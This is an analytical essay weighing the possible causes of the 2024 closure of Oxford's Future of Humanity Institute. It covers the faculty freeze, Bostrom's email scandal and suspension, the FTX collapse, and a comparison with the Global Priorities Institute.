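Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) traces the phrase to a Guardian report of 19 April 2024. He was gentler on his website before the closure was official, writing that FHI had "basically served out its purpose" because its kind of work now had much broader support. He mentioned the "increasingly stifling" faculty bureaucracy only in brackets. A commenter copied the passage into the forum discussion of Sandberg's final report.

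Sandberg agreed about the bureaucracy but not about the purpose. Cherwell quoted him on FHI's "gradual suffocation" by the Faculty, which fits his comparison of FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole in the reef. But he also thought FHI closed too early and could have achieved far more. Carrick Flynn wrote that Oxford killed FHI and that doing so took "a years-long struggle". Flynn's wording suggests intent, which the 308 emails do not prove. One former member wondered to Ough whether academics had envied FHI, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a personal grudge, but neither offered evidence.

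Some insiders put more of the blame on Bostrom, but not on the email. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic of its work, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute in a "deeply political" setting.

Toby Ord's word "overdetermined" less clearly supports either side. If Ord meant it literally, FHI would have closed even without the email, but the email could still have been one of the causes. Ough does not report which causes Ord had in mind, and Ord was giving a eulogy in a pub, so we probably can't infer much from the word.

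FHI's former staff have a reason to prefer the bureaucratic explanation, since it puts the fault with Oxford and leaves out the controversy over their director's email. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is less open to this suspicion because he had publicly criticised Bostrom's apology and still ranked Bostrom's handling of the Faculty first among the causes.

### The press and the critics

Some writers mentioned both events without claiming that one caused the other. On the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai mentioned the "very racist email" and the following year's closure in one sentence, but the only explanation she gave for the closure was Bostrom's own. Cherwell put an accusation of "eugenics on steroids" in its headline, recounted the email scandal, and then gave Oxford's statement. The accusation came from Émile Torres, whose remarks in the article are about FHI's ideology, not why Oxford closed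 it. Cherwell did not report that the scandal led to the closure, though a reader could easily infer it.

Other writers suggested that the email contributed. The bioethics site BioEdge came close to saying so in *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*. Under the question "What went wrong?", it first proposed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then added the email with a "furthermore" and went straight on to the non-renewal. In *Death in academia*, a hostile essay for the Marxist paper Weekly Worker, Demarty (2024) wondered whether FHI's "headwinds" were "perhaps political" and gave the email as a possible example. But he said the institute was in trouble "long before that", and preferred the explanation that its mixture of subjects did not suit Oxford's technical style of philosophy.

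*End of the Future of Humanity*, an essay in Biopolitical Times by a long-standing critic of Bostrom, condemned the email at length but did not name it as a cause of the closure. It suggested instead that the disgrace of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, might have affected Oxford's attitude. The essay ended by suggesting that Oxford was trying to "slide away" from its association with "this kind of thinking". That phrase could include the email, but the suggestion is a guess about Oxford's motive. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* followed Sandberg's account of bureaucratic hurdles.

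Nobody in this group cited a source inside the Faculty. They based their suggestions on the order of events and on how a university seems likely to act.

Ough complained about the Guardian in particular, writing in his book that it made the most of a single donation by Elon Musk and "took the opportunity to invoke its favourite folk devil". Its headline was "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and Ough says the newspaper also retold effective altruism's scandals. He has a point about the headline, since Musk gave £1 million in 2015, while Open Philanthropy granted more than thirteen times as much in 2018 alone. But he objects to the Guardian's emphasis and does not accuse it of getting the cause wrong. In his own chapter, he also presents the apology as part of FHI's decline, introducing it as the point at which a slow death "became a painful one".

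### The freeze came first

The best argument against blaming the email is that FHI was already failing. The freeze began in 2020, and Torres did not find the email until 2022. There is no sign that anyone at Oxford knew of it earlier, so it is very unlikely to have caused the freeze or the departures of 2021 and 2022.

Oxford had also begun to consider FHI's future before the email became public, when a review of the institute's position within the university looked at "various options". Someone consulted for that review described it in a comment on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, after a reader asked whether Bostrom's controversies were partly responsible for the closure. The commenter could not imagine that the email had helped FHI win allies, but said that its relationship with the Faculty and the university was "already highly dysfunctional".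 They did not say whether closure was one of the options. If it was, the Faculty may have spent late 2023 carrying out a plan that predated the scandal.

But the argument from timing is weaker for the 2023 decision not to renew contracts than for the 2020 freeze. The freeze stopped FHI from growing or replacing people, but it did not require the Faculty to let existing staff go, and for three years the Faculty apparently did not. Sandberg says FHI contracts usually lasted two or three years, so many of those who joined before the freeze and were still employed in late 2023 had probably had at least one extension. (Senior staff may have had longer terms.) The non-renewal was therefore a new and harsher decision, and the freeze alone does not explain its timing.

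The decision came within five months of Oxford's clearing Bostrom, so the email could have influenced it. Showing that it did would require explaining how a scandal about his old email led the faculty to stop employing his colleagues.

### Damage to reputation

The simplest possible explanation is that the controversy had made FHI an embarrassment to the university. The Faculty's board had publicly rejected views in the apology as well as the email, and students were angry. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year undergraduate, told Cherwell of her "uttermost disgust" that someone so esteemed had made such comments. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, published anonymously in March 2023, a year before the closure, argued that the apology had complicated FHI's relations with the university, its staff, its funders and its collaborators.

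Closing FHI was a poor way to deal with embarrassment, though. The email was Bostrom's alone, so Oxford could have replaced him as director, as the March post urged, and kept him on as a researcher. There is no report that Oxford asked him to step down. The delay is also odd, because the embarrassment was at its worst in January 2023 and most newspapers had moved on by the end of the year. The closure then prompted new articles about the email.

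The email could still have contributed indirectly, by damaging FHI's reputation. A faculty that was already tired of FHI might have put up with the trouble for the sake of a celebrated institute, and the scandal made FHI less prestigious. This is plausible, and it would explain why the email seems too small a reason on its own. But someone could offer this explanation without any evidence, since it could be true even if nobody in the Faculty ever mentioned the email.

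### The missing director

Bostrom's suspension could have hurt FHI even if nobody at Oxford held the email against the institute. According to the March post, the Faculty had imposed the freeze until FHI "resolved administrative problems". If that is right, FHI could have got the freeze lifted, but it needed someone with authority to agree on changes with the Faculty. Bostrom was forbidden to do this for up to seven months of 2023, and the university would not deal with his staff.

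This explanation is better supported than the reputational one, because Ough's sources describe the suspension and its effects directly. It is also compatible with Oxford's denial, because an official could honestly say that the email had nothing to do with the decision to close FHI, even if the suspension that followed the email had removed FHI's last chance to prevent that decision.

How much FHI lost through Bostrom's absence depends on what he would have done with the time. He had already had more than two years to get the freeze lifted, which one commenter on the March post thought was long enough to conclude that he could not. The post claimed that his micromanagement had driven out between five and ten administrators in a decade. His absence for a few months may have hurt FHI's negotiations less than a more diplomatic director's would have.

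Bostrom may not have been trying very hard by then, either. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, a commenter noted that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which Bostrom's website named as his next employer, had registered as a company in August 2023. Its director, Toby Newberry, had worked at FHI and its sister institute in the Faculty. Oxford cleared Bostrom that same month, and the Faculty had not yet announced the non-renewal, so someone close to him was apparently already preparing a place for him to work outside Oxford. That person may have given up on FHI because of the freeze, the suspension or both. The timing suggests that Bostrom did not expect a long future at FHI when he returned from suspension.

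### FHI's defenders at Oxford

The scandal might also have made it harder for sympathetic people at Oxford to speak up for FHI. An institute in a dispute with its own faculty needs supporters elsewhere in the university, and defending eccentric research and late paperwork is much easier than defending a director under investigation for racism. The person consulted in the earlier review evidently thought the email could only have hurt FHI in this respect.

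FHI did have some friends at Oxford. Ough reports that Ord went on to work at the Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that had funded FHI at the start. But an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, so it may have had few defenders in the Faculty even before the scandal. Nobody has publicly said that they would have supported FHI in 2023 if not for the email. That isn't strong evidence that the email had no effect, because a colleague who decides not to write a letter of support leaves no record and has little reason to mention it later.

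### Oxford's denial

The remaining possibility is that the email made no difference. Oxford reportedly told Bostrom this, but it would probably have said the same if the email had mattered. In August 2023 it had accepted his apology as sincere. Telling him later that the email had led it to close his institute would have undermined that finding and given him grounds to complain that it was punishing him after clearing him. A lack of operational capacity was a much safer reason to give. The denial is still weak evidence that the email made no difference, since Oxford could have refused to answer.

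The August finding is better evidence. If senior people at Oxford had wanted to use the email to get rid of Bostrom or FHI, the investigation would have given them the opportunity, but it ended with Bostrom back in his job. An adverse finding would have been easier to explain publicly than the closure was.

A more suspicious reading is that Oxford gave up the most direct way of removing Bostrom when it cleared him, and let the contracts run out as a quiet alternative. The people who investigated him may not have been the ones who decided on the contracts, and members of the Faculty could still dislike his apology after the university had accepted it. This reading fits the known facts, but they fit equally well with a faculty that had wanted to be rid of FHI since 2020 and waited for the investigation to finish, which requires no hidden motive.

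### FTX

Any damage from the email is hard to separate from the damage done by the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, in November 2022. Bostrom's apology for the email appeared two months later. If Oxford's view of FHI worsened that winter, timing alone cannot show which scandal was responsible.

The FTX fraud hurt effective altruism as a whole, and FHI was closely tied to the movement. Ough writes that "one can imagine the disgruntlement" in the Faculty, and BioEdge writes that effective altruism "probably wasn't welcome" there, but both are conjectures. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had rarely shown much interest or pride in the movement, though this attitude could easily have predated the fraud.

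The email affected FHI specifically, leading to the investigation and the suspension, both unrelated to FTX. So if losing its director seriously harmed FHI, the email controversy was responsible. If the harm was to FHI's reputation, the two scandals probably compounded each other, and a sceptical philosopher in the Faculty may not have distinguished between them. Neither FTX nor the email can explain the freeze, as Demarty points out, because Oxford had imposed it before Bankman-Fried's downfall.

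### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) provides a rough test of the FTX explanation, because it belonged to the same Faculty as FHI and had some of the same funders. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, thought GPI was probably the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. GPI also employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism whom Cherwell described as a friend of Bankman-Fried. If the Faculty had been trying to rid itself of effective altruism after FTX, GPI should have been at least as much at risk as FHI.

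GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed. After February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2.4 million for its running costs, to be paid partly through Oxford University. Oxford was evidently still willing to house an institute devoted to effective altruism's questions and to take the movement's money for it. The collapse alone is therefore unlikely to have caused FHI's closure, although it could have harmed FHI more than GPI because FHI was already in trouble.

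GPI is less useful for judging the email's effect. It had no comparable scandal and it outlived FHI, but the Faculty was treating the two institutes differently long before the email became known at Oxford in 2023. According to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, GPI had grown continuously since 2018 and had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021, a year into FHI's freeze.

Commenters under the March post disagreed about the cause. One called the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) an "existence proof" that an institute of this kind could work with Oxford, which implied that FHI's management was at fault. Another replied that FHI's research was stranger and more controversial, so even an excellent director might have failed. The first, citing inside information, answered that the research had very little to do with the closure, since FHI had pursued a similar agenda for years with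 the university's support. A third thought FHI's own first decade was better proof that such an institute could work with Oxford. GPI's history supports both sides to some extent, since its researchers published steadily in journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, which reflected how they worked as much as what they studied.

The comparison is also weaker than it once was. Ough's 2025 book still presented GPI as the institute that had "survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy", but GPI closed that July. While the reason is unknown, its closure is weak evidence about FHI's. Even if the reason were known, GPI would be a single case, and it differed from FHI in age, size, management and research style as well as in its director's past. A closer match would be an institute that the Faculty froze in 2020 but whose director had no scandal in 2023, and no such institute is known.
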